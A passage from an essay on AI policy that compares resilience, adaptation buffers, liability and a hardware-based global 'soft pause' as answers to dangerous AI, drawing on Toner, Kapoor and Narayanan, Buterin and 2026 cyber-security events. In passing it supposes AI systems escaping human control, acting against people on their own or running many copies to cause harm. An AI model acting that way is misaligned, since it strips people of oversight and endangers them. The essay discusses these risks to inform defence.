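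Unlike most laws, rights for AI might influence a hidden system without its maker's cooperation. A home-trained AI that wanted resources might contact a bank or a court and claim them openly instead of stealing them. But it would have to know about the offer, believe it and want something that people could provide. Trade would not satisfy an AI trained to destroy things. The game also treats AI as one player, whereas thousands of makers could produce thousands of systems with different goals, and even if peace suited 99% of them, the rest could attack.

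### Preparing before a capability spreads

Society can also make itself harder to harm, whoever builds the dangerous AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, presents this as necessary alongside changing what AI systems can do. They define resilience as the capacity to adapt. People can adapt by avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them or repairing the damage. All three are possible with bank fraud, but nobody could repair the damage if humanity died out.

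In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes the frontier of AI from any fixed level of ability. She compares the falling cost of reaching a fixed level to a bomb needing less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with enough soil. Permanently restricting a dangerous ability would therefore become more intrusive and less effective.

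Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their systems. They could lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, and by delaying the release of the most dangerous models without trying to contain them forever.

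She warns that the buffer may be too short. New techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and several threats could arrive at once. She also says her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

The buffer also depends on someone seeing the danger before it causes harm. If a person discovered a cheap way to train general AI at home and told nobody, officials might not learn of it until it had done damage. Governments would have at least some warning if a large company found the method first or the discoverer published it.

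In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour resilience partly because a policy of keeping dangerous models out of people's hands could collapse after "a single technical breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train". Defences spread across society would not all fail at once. For instance, someone who wants to harm people with a virus still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skills, and officials can make each step harder.

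Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. Such tools have been faster than any human for years, and anyone can download them. Companies used them to fix their own products, and had an advantage over attackers because they knew their systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes were painful, as when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

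This is good evidence that open access to a powerful tool need not end in disaster, but it concerns attacks that people survived and learned from. Losing its computers badly harms a hospital but doesn't shut down every other hospital, whereas a contagious virus can spread worldwide before anyone has learned how to respond. The argument also starts from its two authors' view that AI is a "normal technology", which they set out in Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. If an AI could plan and act against people on its own, the history of search tools would be a much poorer guide.

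### Did defenders keep up in 2026?

The clearest test in 2026 was Anthropic's Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting about it with bank heads, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Banks were therefore warned while access to the model was still restricted.

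The buffer lasted only about five months, until Zhipu's open-weight model reached a similar level. The security expert Alex Stamos pointed out in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 875 Transcript* that other models could already find flaws. Having more such models gives defenders more tools, but restricting any one of them does less to slow attackers.

Finding a flaw protects people only after somebody fixes it and users install the fix. A large bank can have specialists do this within days, while a small hospital may depend on an old machine that it cannot easily update. Kapoor and Narayanan consider defensive programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as most at risk. They also think the US government has done far too little to help, because the work requires new funding and cooperation among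 many agencies.

Even wealthy targets remained vulnerable, since the AI-assisted break-ins at South Korean banks came months after the American meeting. But ransomware victims had become less likely to pay, partly because they were better prepared. These cases are too few to show whether attackers or defenders gained more overall. A better measure would be the share of vulnerable machines that their owners fix before attackers reach them, with hospitals and schools counted separately from banks.

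### Liability first, with a pause in reserve

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, combines defence with two kinds of regulation. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. According to Coinlive, he would begin with liability for people who use AI, offer it to others or develop it.

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would add what he calls a global "soft pause". Chips in the most powerful computers would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep working. These bodies could withhold the signatures to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, Bitcoinist reports, giving people time to respond to an emergency.

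This order delays the most burdensome measure until the danger is clearer. But the signature system would have to be in place before the emergency, since nobody could quickly add it to chips already in use. Governments would also have to recognise the emergency in time, and a fast-spreading virus might leave them only days.

The pause would also cover only industrial-scale hardware. It could stop a dangerous AI from running millions of copies in data centres, which might prevent serious harm if the AI needed that many to cause it. But the pause would not switch off gaming PCs, and if a few of those were enough to train and run general AI, it would slow the large organisations that might be building defences without slowing people developing AI at home.
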